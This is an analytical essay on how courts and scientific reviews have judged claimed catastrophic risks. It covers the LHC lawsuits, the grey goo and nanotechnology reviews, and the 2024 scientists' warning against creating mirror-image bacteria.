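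Three appeal judges upheld the dismissal in August 2010. Their short decision, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), held that Wagner lacked *standing*, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff must show a real injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The judges said that an injury requires a "credible threat of harm" and that Wagner had alleged "potential adverse consequences" at most. They added that the American government's failure to write a study would not cause the Earth's destruction. An order against that government would also have had no effect on CERN, which Wagner had never properly served with the lawsuit.

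The US government's lack of control over CERN was enough to decide the appeal. The judges also assessed the danger, finding that Wagner had shown no credible threat, but they did not discuss any physics. A better-prepared plaintiff therefore could not learn from the decision what would make such a threat credible.

### Strasbourg and Karlsruhe

On 26 August 2008, a group of critics asked the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg for an emergency order to keep the LHC from starting. Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* describes the critics as physicists, professors and students, mostly from Germany and Austria. The court refused the order three days later in an e-mail that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the refusal left open their claim that the experiment violated the right to life.

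Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, gave a much fuller answer. A German woman living in Zurich feared the planet might have less than five years left, much as Otto Rössler had predicted. She wanted the German government to use its position as a CERN member to limit the LHC to energies that older machines had already reached. Lower courts turned her down, so she complained to the Constitutional Court that Germany was failing to protect her constitutional right to life. The judges agreed that she needn't wait for a full trial, because the LHC would reach the disputed energy first. But on 18 February 2010 they refused to take the case, because she had not shown a danger.

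Under their order, BVerfG (2010), the worse a possible harm is, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and science must rule out an apocalyptic harm for practical purposes. Officials have to analyse the risk and consider every tenable scientific view. They don't have to disprove every warning, because that requirement would make experiments at the frontier of physics impossible. The judges also held that courts can't settle a scientific controversy, so they checked whether the government had assessed the risk responsibly, and found that it had.

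The judges said the state has to respond to a warning only if its author deals with attempts to refute it, avoids relying on ideas that contradict well-established science, and describes a chain of events that others could check. The woman had relied partly on "atto-quasars" and superfluidity, ideas that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges found that she had not offered "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

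The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from this. The judges contrasted her complaint with their earlier cases on nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that reactors contained deadly radioactivity but disputed whether engineers could control it. With the LHC, the government denied that the hazard existed. Under this ruling, the state has to rule out a disputed hazard only after the person alleging it has made a coherent case that it could happen.

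This seems a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, but the order is unclear about cases in the middle. The state must act when scientists are discussing a comprehensible route to catastrophe, but a purely theoretical minority view doesn't count against the government merely because nobody has refuted it. Rainer Plaga based his black-hole scenario on a published model and answered his critics in detail, and the scenario could fit either description.

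### Judging the physicists instead of the physics

No collider suit had reached the merits, so in *The Black Hole Case* Eric Johnson worked out what would happen if one did. He imagined a judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which would stop the activity until a full trial that may be years away. Under one common American test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favour. The end of the world outweighs any delay to research, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions are serious. Johnson admitted that after long study he still couldn't say which physicists were right, and a judge might have only ten days before the hearing.

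The usual legal tests for scientific testimony don't help much in these cases. American judges screen such testimony partly by asking whether anyone can test the theory behind it and whether other scientists accept it. An experiment that confirmed the critics' theory would destroy the Earth, and Johnson gives little weight to the consensus among particle physicists because they wanted the collider to run.

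Cost-benefit analysis is no better. Richard Posner had estimated that Brookhaven's collider would bring benefits of $2.1 billion over ten years and cost $1.7 billion. He valued human extinction at $500 trillion, based on $50,000 a life, and assumed a one-in-a-million chance of it over the ten years:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10<sup>-6</sup> × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. (He seems not to have doubled the total to allow for future generations, as Posner did. Doubling it cuts the gain to about $950 million, which doesn't affect Johnson's point.) Posner had admitted that he plucked his figure for annual benefits "out of the air", so Johnson's numbers were no less reasonable than Posner's.

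He proposed that judges examine the people and the process behind a safety argument, by asking four questions:

1. Is the underlying theory new, or changing quickly?
2. How likely is the work to contain mistakes, given its length, assumptions and data?
3. Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have misled the reviewers?
4. Do the reviewers gain if the answer is "safe"?

Johnson thought CERN did badly on all four. For example, Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for five of their eight white dwarfs, and the astronomers who made those observations had no reason to expect that anyone would use them to judge a collider's safety. Johnson thought it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on five of its own employees to declare a drug safe. He also argued that a physicist with private doubts had little to gain by speaking up. If the machine ran safely, the doubter would look foolish,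 and if it never ran, nobody could prove the doubter right. Lawyers could question scientists under oath to find out whether anyone had kept quiet for such reasons.

Some of Johnson's evidence is weak. At a talk at CERN, John Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, but it is at least as likely that Ellis was only joking.

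A bigger problem is that all four questions concern the chance that the safety argument is flawed, P(not A) in Ord's formula, and not the chance of disaster if it is flawed, P(X|not A). Biased reviewers with a new theory may still be right, and the critics' theories were at least as new and had passed fewer checks. A judge would also need to ask how many unlikely things must all be true before anyone is in danger. A layperson can follow that question fairly well, and for the LHC the answer favours CERN. Johnson thought the odds of disaster slim and took no position on whether a court should stop the machine.

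### The gap in American law

In 2016 Johnson turned to experiments that the US government runs itself, such as Brookhaven's. He found that the law largely leaves federal agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough.

The main obstacle is *sovereign immunity*, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has given consent in several laws, but none fits a collider case well. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim compensation for harm that federal employees cause through negligence. It excludes decisions that the law leaves to an official's discretion, and Johnson argues that deciding how much risk an experiment may carry is one of them. The Act also provides only for money after the harm is done, which would be useless if the harm killed everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act governs how agencies make regulations and decide individual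 cases, but almost none of it applies to an agency carrying out an experiment. Its general clauses could support a lawsuit, but they don't clearly provide for one, so a judge can easily decline to allow it. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before agencies ran science on today's scale.

Johnson points out that federal regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The Department of Energy started its Brookhaven collider after a review that gave 1 in 10,000 as one upper bound on the risk to the whole planet, and no outside body had to approve that risk. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the 1 in 10,000 figure is an upper bound.

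His other example is Cassini, a NASA spacecraft that left for Saturn in 1997 carrying 72 pounds of plutonium. To gain speed, it had to swing past the Earth in 1999 at 42,300 miles an hour. The hazard was undoubtedly possible, since inhaled plutonium can cause cancer. NASA put the chance of Cassini burning up in the atmosphere at less than one in a million. It estimated that this would cause about 5,000 deaths, while outside critics' estimates ran from 200,000 to 40 million. NASA also put the chance of an accident from a software error at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely in August 1999, but within weeks NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because of the mix-up over units. The figure of 3 in a trillion is hard to believe, even though only some software errors would have sent Cassini into the Earth.

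Johnson concluded that courts should hear suits over such experiments and decide for themselves whether the risk was acceptable, instead of asking only whether the agency had been reasonable. He argued that agencies want their projects to go ahead and that their scientists are prone to misjudging the risks, while a judge has no stake in the project. German judges do almost the opposite and leave the assessment to the government. Johnson's approach would have applied to Brookhaven but not to the LHC, which no American agency controlled.

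### Would courts do better?

Judges' lack of expertise matters less for some mistakes than for others. A judge needs no physics to see that an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth is not "a comfortable margin of error", and a lawyer could have got the Brookhaven reviewers to admit it in a few minutes. But a court could hardly have decided between Plaga and his critics, who differed by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup> over how brightly a black hole shines. Johnson himself failed to notice Kent's mistaken figure, which suggests that judges could miss such errors too.

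Injunctions could also stop a lot of harmless research. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which a railway sued a coal company whose mining might bring a mountainside down on the railway's trains. The appeal judges thought a fatal landslide unlikely but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would forbid almost everything. In 1892 a New York court had refused to stop a builder from blasting rock because an injunction would "put an end to all public improvements". Nobody in either case disputed that landslides and explosions happen, so applying the 1946 rule to a hazard that may be physically impossible would be a much bigger step. A court could instead order a fresh assessment by people with no stake in the experiment, which would cost far less than a long shutdown and would answer Johnson's main complaint about the reviews.

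The hardest problem is that anyone can claim that an experiment will end the world. Johnson acknowledged that if judges stopped whatever they couldn't understand, "frivolous objectors" could halt any sufficiently complicated project. The German judges gave the same reason for demanding a coherent case. Johnson's four questions don't solve this, because they test only the experiment's defenders. Courts would do better to apply the German requirements first and save Johnson's closer scrutiny for warnings that meet them. Under this approach, the woman from Zurich would still have lost, but Plaga might have got a hearing.

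## Grey goo and the nanotechnology reviews, 1986 to 2006

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined *molecular assemblers*, machines small enough to build things by placing molecules one at a time. He thought assemblers could make almost anything, including more assemblers. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, 36 doublings in ten hours would turn one machine into 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion. Drexler pointed out that the growth would stop when the machines ran out of raw materials, so the worst case was a machine that could use living things. He wrote that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, reprints the passage in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000).

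Few people outside the field worried about this until April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make humans an endangered species. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) says that Joy wanted society to "relinquish" these technologies, and that his essay introduced many campaign groups to dangers futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until scientists had dealt with the safety issues. A document from an April 2003 U.S. House of Representatives hearing noted that many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction, but that his article had energised the debate.

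That same month, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* says that he had asked questions about nanotechnology, and cites the astronomer Martin Rees as saying that the idea of grey goo broke no known physical law. Charles wrote the following year that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet.

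The science journalist Roger Highfield, criticising the prince in *The Spectator*, called it "entirely potty" to think that humans could shuffle nature's building blocks more than nature already had. His argument resembles the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders, but it is much weaker, because cosmic rays produce collisions like those in a collider, whereas evolution has produced only the kinds of machine that can arise through small changes to living cells.

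### How fast could it spread?

Freitas published his analysis in the same month as Joy's essay. He accepted for the sake of argument that someone could build machines that ate the biosphere, and asked what would slow them down. He listed their need for energy and chemical elements, the speed at which they could travel, the resistance of living ecosystems and the heat they would give off. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner. He concluded that in every scenario he examined, people who were watching for the machines could detect them early.

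Twenty months is much longer than Drexler's "days", but the extra time helps only if someone has a defence ready. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, restated the view that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Joy objected that the defences might themselves be dangerous. This was a reasonable concern, because a defence that had to spread across the world and destroy replicators would share some of their worst features.

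### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes. He had also led the campaign for a national research programme in nanotechnology, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with getting him interested in the field. But in September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that Drexler's assemblers could not exist. The article's subtitle, which Drexler cites in an open letter, was a question about how soon people would see such robots, followed by "The simple answer is never."

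Smalley had two objections. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and he thought an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each of them. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happened. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach when the assembler had to release it.

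Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler complained that his designs had no fingers of the kind Smalley described. He had proposed moving whole reactive molecules into position. He pointed out that enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already do chemistry without gripping every atom.

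Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and asked where the assembler would get one. Enzymes work in water, so a machine that used them couldn't make anything unstable in water. Living things can't produce silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. A machine based on water would be a kind of life, with the weaknesses of living things. One that worked without water would need, he wrote, "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

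Drexler answered that he meant neither. His proposed "nanofactories" would use computers and conveyors, as an ordinary factory does, and would bring molecules together mechanically in the right position to react. They would contain no enzymes, cells or roaming robots. Holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each device to carry out around a million steps a second. He said the supporting calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* had survived a decade of scrutiny.

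This didn't persuade Smalley, who wrote that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, but rarely the one you wanted, and he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work was anything but "a very, very short list". He closed by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had recently read 30 school essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half of the pupils assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

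The exchange ended without either man changing his mind. Neither had settled the matter, since nobody had built the devices and whether enough reactions would work was a question for experiments. The New Atlantis, a magazine of technology and politics, was therefore too generous to Drexler when it claimed that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against him. In his last letter, Smalley repeated that nobody could build such an assembler, but he hadn't shown that too few reactions would work, only that he had yet to see a convincing argument that enough would. He also wrongly treated Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" as a tacit admission that the idea couldn't work.

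Smalley's argument also shows that the broadest version of his claim is false, since bacteria are microscopic machines that copy themselves from common materials. The dispute was therefore about replicators made in some other way, particularly whether they could avoid the limits of life in water.

Both Smalley and Drexler had a stake in the dispute. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute says he was trying to protect government funding, but Drexler co-founded the institute, so it isn't a neutral source. Drexler wanted the government to pay for a large engineering programme based on his ideas. He also asked twice in the letters for an independent scientific review.

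### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had relied on self-copying assemblers to make things cheaply. He and Phoenix now argued that manufacturers didn't need a self-contained machine that could find its own energy and materials. A factory could instead combine many specialised tools that together made the parts for another factory. Output could still grow exponentially, but no single machine could reproduce on its own. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology compare one of these machines, taken out of its factory, to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

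The publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, says Drexler "admits" this, which makes it sound like a retraction. Phoenix and Drexler had argued only that replicators were unnecessary. That makes an accident less likely, because a company that doesn't need free-living replicators has little reason to develop them, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to build one as a weapon. Drexler also complained that fear of grey goo had diverted attention from more serious matters, such as competition between countries to develop the technology.

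### The British review of 2004

In June 2003, two months after the headlines about Prince Charles, the British government asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. It wanted to know what the field covered, where it was heading, what health, environmental and ethical problems it might cause, and whether it needed new regulation. Grey goo was therefore a small part of the study. Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the working group, which took evidence from scientists, companies and campaign groups and commissioned research on public attitudes.

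In November 2003 the Royal Society published a report of the study's workshop, where many participants had dismissed self-replicating nanorobots as probably impossible. Some experts at the workshop wanted more research on the risks from nanotubes and other *nanoparticles*, tiny pieces of material that might harm people in unpredictable ways. Unlike nanorobots, these particles already existed, and workers were handling them.

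The final report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies: Opportunities and Uncertainties*, came out in July 2004 and dealt with self-replicating robots in an annex. The working group found no evidence that anyone would develop them in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing problems. It recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until scientists knew more, and asked the government to fund a research programme on their toxicity.

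This was more cautious than the opinion many had expressed at the workshop. "No evidence that anyone will build it soon" is a forecast about engineering, and it would still be true of a machine that engineers could build in 50 years' time.

### What Congress asked in 2003

On 3 December 2003, two days after the date of the magazine issue with Smalley and Drexler's letters, a new law required the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to carry out two studies. One was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for making materials and devices. The other was to assess the need for standards or strategies for responsible development, and Congress specifically listed "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into natural environments. The council's *Statement of Task* reproduces the law's wording.

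The first request used the term *self-assembly*, which usually means that molecules arrange themselves into a structure without anyone steering them, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, told Nanotechnology Now that this was obviously feasible and needed no study. She said someone had changed the wording, and that the legislative history showed Congress had meant molecular manufacturing, which was Drexler's idea. The committee decided to consider both.

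#### Could anyone build such machines?

The committee held a workshop in February 2005 and published its conclusions in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its larger National Research Council report. It found that self-assembly clearly worked for simple materials and devices. Complicated ones were difficult because self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts.

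For example, suppose that each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going in wrongly. The chance that an object with *n* parts has no faults is

(1 − 10<sup>-4</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that an object has no faulty parts is about 90% for 1,000 parts, 37% for 10,000 and 10<sup>-44</sup> for a million, so practically every million-part object would be faulty. The committee did not treat this as proof that complex molecular manufacturing was impossible, because cells and ordinary factories have the same problem and solve it by sorting parts and correcting errors. Any successful system would need to do something similar.

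The committee found Drexler's proposals hard to evaluate. His arguments used accepted science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps in an experiment. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it. The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. The comparison was apt but not much help in deciding whether Drexler was right, since Tsiolkovsky was right about space travel more than 50 years before Sputnik, but nobody has yet built a space elevator.

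The National Academies committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute welcomed this as support for more experiments. That reading is fair, but the committee did not endorse Drexler's forecasts.

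#### The question about replicators

The committee's answer to the second request was much less satisfactory. The chapter on responsible development in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concentrates on health, safety and the environment. It surveys research on nanoparticles and the rules that might apply to them, but does not discuss self-replicating machines or the consequences of releasing them. Congress had named this hazard in the law, but the committee neither assessed it nor explained the omission.

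The committee had good reasons to worry about nanoparticles. Two research groups had put carbon nanotubes into the windpipes of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary fine particles such as carbon black. Yet published studies of ordinary fine particles outnumbered those of manufactured nanomaterials by about 100 to 1, and scientists couldn't safely assume that the two would behave alike. *A Matter of Size* concluded that nobody could yet assess the risk from nanomaterials rigorously, and recommended more research and some precautions in the meantime.

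The committee was willing to recommend precautions before anyone had established how dangerous nanoparticles were. It had evidence from animal experiments, and people were already breathing the particles at work. Neither kind of evidence existed for replicators, which justified giving them a lower priority but not leaving them out.

### The Foresight guidelines

People who believed replicators were possible wrote the most detailed rules about them. In February 1999, Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and others met in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) contains the sixth draft and its history. Joy attended one of the discussions in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to buy insurance.

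The guidelines define an *autonomous replicator* as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions needed to make another device like itself. An early draft required that artificial replicators be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. By 2006 Jacobstein had added Phoenix and Drexler's argument that manufacturing didn't need autonomous replicators. He wrote that a determined group might still engineer one as a weapon, "with considerable difficulty", and that governments might need defences against it.

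Jacobstein opposed a ban because, he argued, even one that was 99.99% effective could leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01% who ignored it. He preferred self-regulation, and cited as a precedent the American guidelines on genetic engineering, which privately funded researchers had followed voluntarily. Foresight's guidelines relied on scorecards that researchers, companies and governments would use to rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

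This was a weak form of control, because an organisation could give itself a 5 without anyone checking, and one that intended to build a weapon wouldn't fill in the form. Jacobstein acknowledged that determined people could get around most guidelines, and that explicit talk of long-term risks and regulation had made these guidelines hard to get accepted. He hoped that later versions might become the basis for enforceable law. In the meantime, the guidelines had little to regulate, since nobody was close to building a replicator.

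### Was grey goo impossible or only remote?

Neither official review showed that grey goo was impossible. Smalley argued that self-replicating nanobots were impossible, but his objection to fingers did not apply to the designs Drexler was defending, and his other objection was that nobody knew how to do the chemistry. The British working group thought the danger was too far off to worry about, and the American committee thought nobody could predict what molecular manufacturing would eventually achieve. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) similarly described visions of grey goo as "probably wide of the mark".

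These conclusions are much weaker than the ones physicists reached about the atmosphere or the colliders. Konopinski and his colleagues had a definite reaction to study, so they could compare how fast burning air would gain and lose heat. Reviewers of grey goo had no agreed machine to study. If a reviewer showed that one design wouldn't work, a supporter could answer, as Drexler did, that he had meant another.

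Both Smalley and the American committee expected the supporters of molecular manufacturing to prove that it was feasible. This rule is sensible for deciding which research to fund, but it is a problem for safety, because the most convincing way to prove that someone could build a dangerous replicator would be to build one. Reviewers could have avoided this problem by identifying smaller advances that would have to come first, such as reliable mechanical control of many different reactions, and recommending another review if researchers achieved them. The American committee did ask for small "proof-of-principle" experiments, but it wanted them to advance the field and did not suggest using them as warning signs.

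Still, setting grey goo aside probably did more good than harm. The ETC Group's moratorium would have stopped much work on drugs, electronics and materials that had nothing to do with replicators. Concentrating on nanoparticles directed attention and a little money to a hazard people already faced. The US government planned to spend $38.5 million on health and safety research in 2006, when one campaign group wanted $100 million a year. The forecast that nobody would soon build a self-replicating nanorobot has held up for more than twenty years.

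As a result, deliberate misuse went unexamined. Phoenix, Drexler and Jacobstein all treated accidents as avoidable, which left weapons as the main concern, but neither official review assessed how hard it would be to build a weapon or defend against one. Drexler had also warned Smalley that calming the public with false claims of impossibility could cause a backlash against scientists, but none followed, perhaps because most people stopped thinking about grey goo.

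No official body appears to have reassessed grey goo between 2020 and 2026. Scientists now worry about another self-replicating hazard, mirror life, which would be made of biological molecules and work in water, so nobody would have to invent the chemistry that Smalley said was missing.

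## The 2024 warning about mirror life

On 12 December 2024, *Science* published a three-page article in which 38 researchers argued that nobody should create mirror life. Nobody could yet create it, though some of the researchers had once hoped to.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right gloves, aren't interchangeable. Chemists call this property *chirality*. With a few exceptions, living things use only one form of each molecule. Their DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in their proteins are left-handed. Nobody knows why life settled on these forms.

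The molecules in a cell work by fitting together, so their handedness matters. A mirror-image protein can't bind the molecules that the ordinary protein binds, but it binds their mirror images just as well. If every molecule in a bacterium were reversed, all the parts would still fit together. Chemistry depends on electromagnetism, which acts the same way on mirror images. (The weak nuclear force does not, but its effect on molecules is extremely small.) Adamala and colleagues therefore expected a mirror bacterium to work just like the ordinary one it copied, given food it could use.

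Established science, which counted against the collider hazards, therefore counts in favour of this one being possible.

As far as anyone knows, nature has never produced a mirror organism. Evolution changes living things in small steps, and no small step reverses all of a cell's molecules at once. Biologists therefore have no natural evidence of what a mirror organism would do outside a laboratory, whereas the collider reviewers could point to billions of years of harmless cosmic-ray collisions. Chemists have made many individual mirror molecules, and some may become useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the *Science* article, raises no objection to these molecules, which can't reproduce.

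### An attractive idea, 1992 to 2019

Louis Pasteur discovered molecular handedness in 1848 and later wondered what would happen if someone swapped life's molecules for their mirror images. The central worry of the 2024 article was in print by 1992, when a team reported the first mirror-image protein and two chemists at Purdue University, Brewster and Laskowski, responded with a letter to *Science*. In *Opening remarks* at a workshop on mirror biology, Smith (2025) quoted their warning that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". They advised anyone who wanted to make it to think the matter through "before getting started".

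*Wired* magazine returned to the subject in 2010 with *Building a parallel universe*, an article about scientists who wanted to create a mirror image of life. It began with one of them listening to a lecture by the geneticist Craig Venter, who later signed the 2024 warning. The article noted that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit its numbers, and that its makers "would have to keep an eye on that".

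A bacterium can do damage without fitting its host's molecules. It only has to keep multiplying in the wrong place, and a host that can't interact with it can't stop it. Others took this lack of interaction as a reason for confidence. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026), the geneticist George Church, who also signed the 2024 article, and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not interact with other living things. Industry could then use mirror organisms that were immune to natural infection.

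In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. Biologists might learn from them how cells work and how life began, and might use them to manufacture mirror-image drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended. The foundation awarded grants, and funders in China and Germany also backed mirror biology.

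Glass recalled that nobody at the meeting was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. He also thought that chemists and cell biologists didn't know about each other's progress. The 1992 warning had been easy to ignore because mirror life seemed remote. By the time it seemed less remote, the people working towards it had no particular reason to think about immune systems.

### How the worry spread

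The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its staff suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the funder began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt became alarmed, but the problem involved several fields outside his expertise. Over dinner in February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning.

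Relman couldn't find a flaw in the argument that mirror cells would be dangerous. He consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and later told Ornes that he had hoped one of them would. He then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the University of Chicago, and a growing group of others. In late 2023 and early 2024 they asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

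Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first. Mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he saw no reason a mirror-image shape would be a problem. He changed his mind when he considered that before the body makes antibodies, other immune cells must detect and take hold of the invader, using molecules that are themselves left- or right-handed.

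Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had shared one of the 2019 grants. She told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that the practical benefits that had drawn her and her colleagues to the field were now "the reasons we're terrified of it". The ability to evade the immune system, which makes a drug useful, might make a bacterium lethal. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff visited him to discuss the arguments on both sides. He realised that his past 20 years of work might be helping to make a catastrophe possible.

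These changes of mind are better evidence than the same opinions from people who had always opposed the research. Adamala and Glass argued against their own interests, with grants, reputations and years of work at stake. By contrast, most of the physicists who reviewed the colliders wanted the machines to run.

### The article and the technical report

Glass and Szostak chaired the working group that wrote the article. Its 38 members came from ten countries, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and worked in nine, according to JCVI's press release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024). They included synthetic biologists, immunologists, plant scientists, microbial ecologists, evolutionary biologists, biosecurity specialists and experts on detecting life on other planets. Jaspreet Pannu, a physician at Stanford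 and Johns Hopkins, led the core drafting group of six, and the other authors commented on later drafts.

The detailed evidence is in a 299-page technical report, which 19 of the 38 helped write. Most readers will see only the short article. According to the American Association of Immunologists in *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research*, David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought that the article exaggerated the danger and that the report was more measured.

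The accepted manuscript, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, discloses that Open Philanthropy lent staff to the working group and funded four of its members. A new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, also provided staff and money. Its donors were Open Philanthropy, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison, and the Packard and Moore foundations. The Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* declares that the institute and the staff involved received no funding related to the research, but it lists as key staff Sebastian Oehm and James Smith, both of whom the manuscript names as funded. The two statements may rest on different definitions of funding.

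Open Philanthropy was looking for catastrophic risks, which could have made the group it supported more inclined to find one. The number of signatures is also weak evidence of what biologists in general believed, because anyone unconvinced would presumably not have signed. Asking experts to disprove the hypothesis resembled the use of devil's advocates, which Ord and his co-authors had recommended for safety reviews. It was a good way to catch mistakes, but the people who organised the challenge also judged whether it had succeeded.

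#### Why they went public

Before publication, Relman and his colleagues briefed the White House, American defence and intelligence officials, the United Nations, and the governments of Britain and Singapore. They also spoke to research funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said they were trying "to not blindside anybody".

The scientists who issued the warning chose to speak early because nobody yet had much to lose. Drew Endy, a bioengineer and co-author, told Stanford University (2024) that an attempt to build a mirror cell would cost about $500 million and that no one had organised one. He thought ten years ahead was the right time to act, before a single group or country decided to try by itself. CERN's management, by comparison, received its 2008 safety review when the collider was nearly finished and the first beam was a few months away. Endy also worried that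 the warning would add to an instinctive public fear of biotechnology, but thought it better to bring such fears into the open.

### The argument for danger

The case has two main parts, one about infection and one about ecology.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Nearly all the bacterial molecules known to trigger the human immune system have a handedness, so their mirror images might fail to trigger it. A weak initial response would also weaken the later defences that depend on it, including antibodies. Experiments support this, since individual mirror proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies. Adamala and colleagues thought that plants and invertebrates had similar weaknesses, although biologists know less about their immune systems.

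Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small injuries, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might keep multiplying until they killed the host. Most germs are dangerous to only a few species, but "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" warned that one mirror organism could infect many, because it would not need any special adaptation to its host.

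Outside the body, viruses and single-celled predators keep ordinary bacteria in check. The viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the predators might be unable to digest them. However, mirror bacteria would be worse at using much of the food around them. Many of the authors at first expected this to keep them from surviving outside a laboratory, but Glass told Scientific American that the technical report found that there was enough for them to live on. The authors compared mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural enemies. If the bacteria became established, people, animals and plants would face repeated exposure, and the loss of some species might damage the ecosystems that depended on them.

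Adamala and her co-authors doubted that anyone could reverse this. Treatments might protect some patients or crops, but nobody could apply them across every soil and ocean while the bacteria kept evolving. According to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks, ecological countermeasures would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

### How sure the authors were

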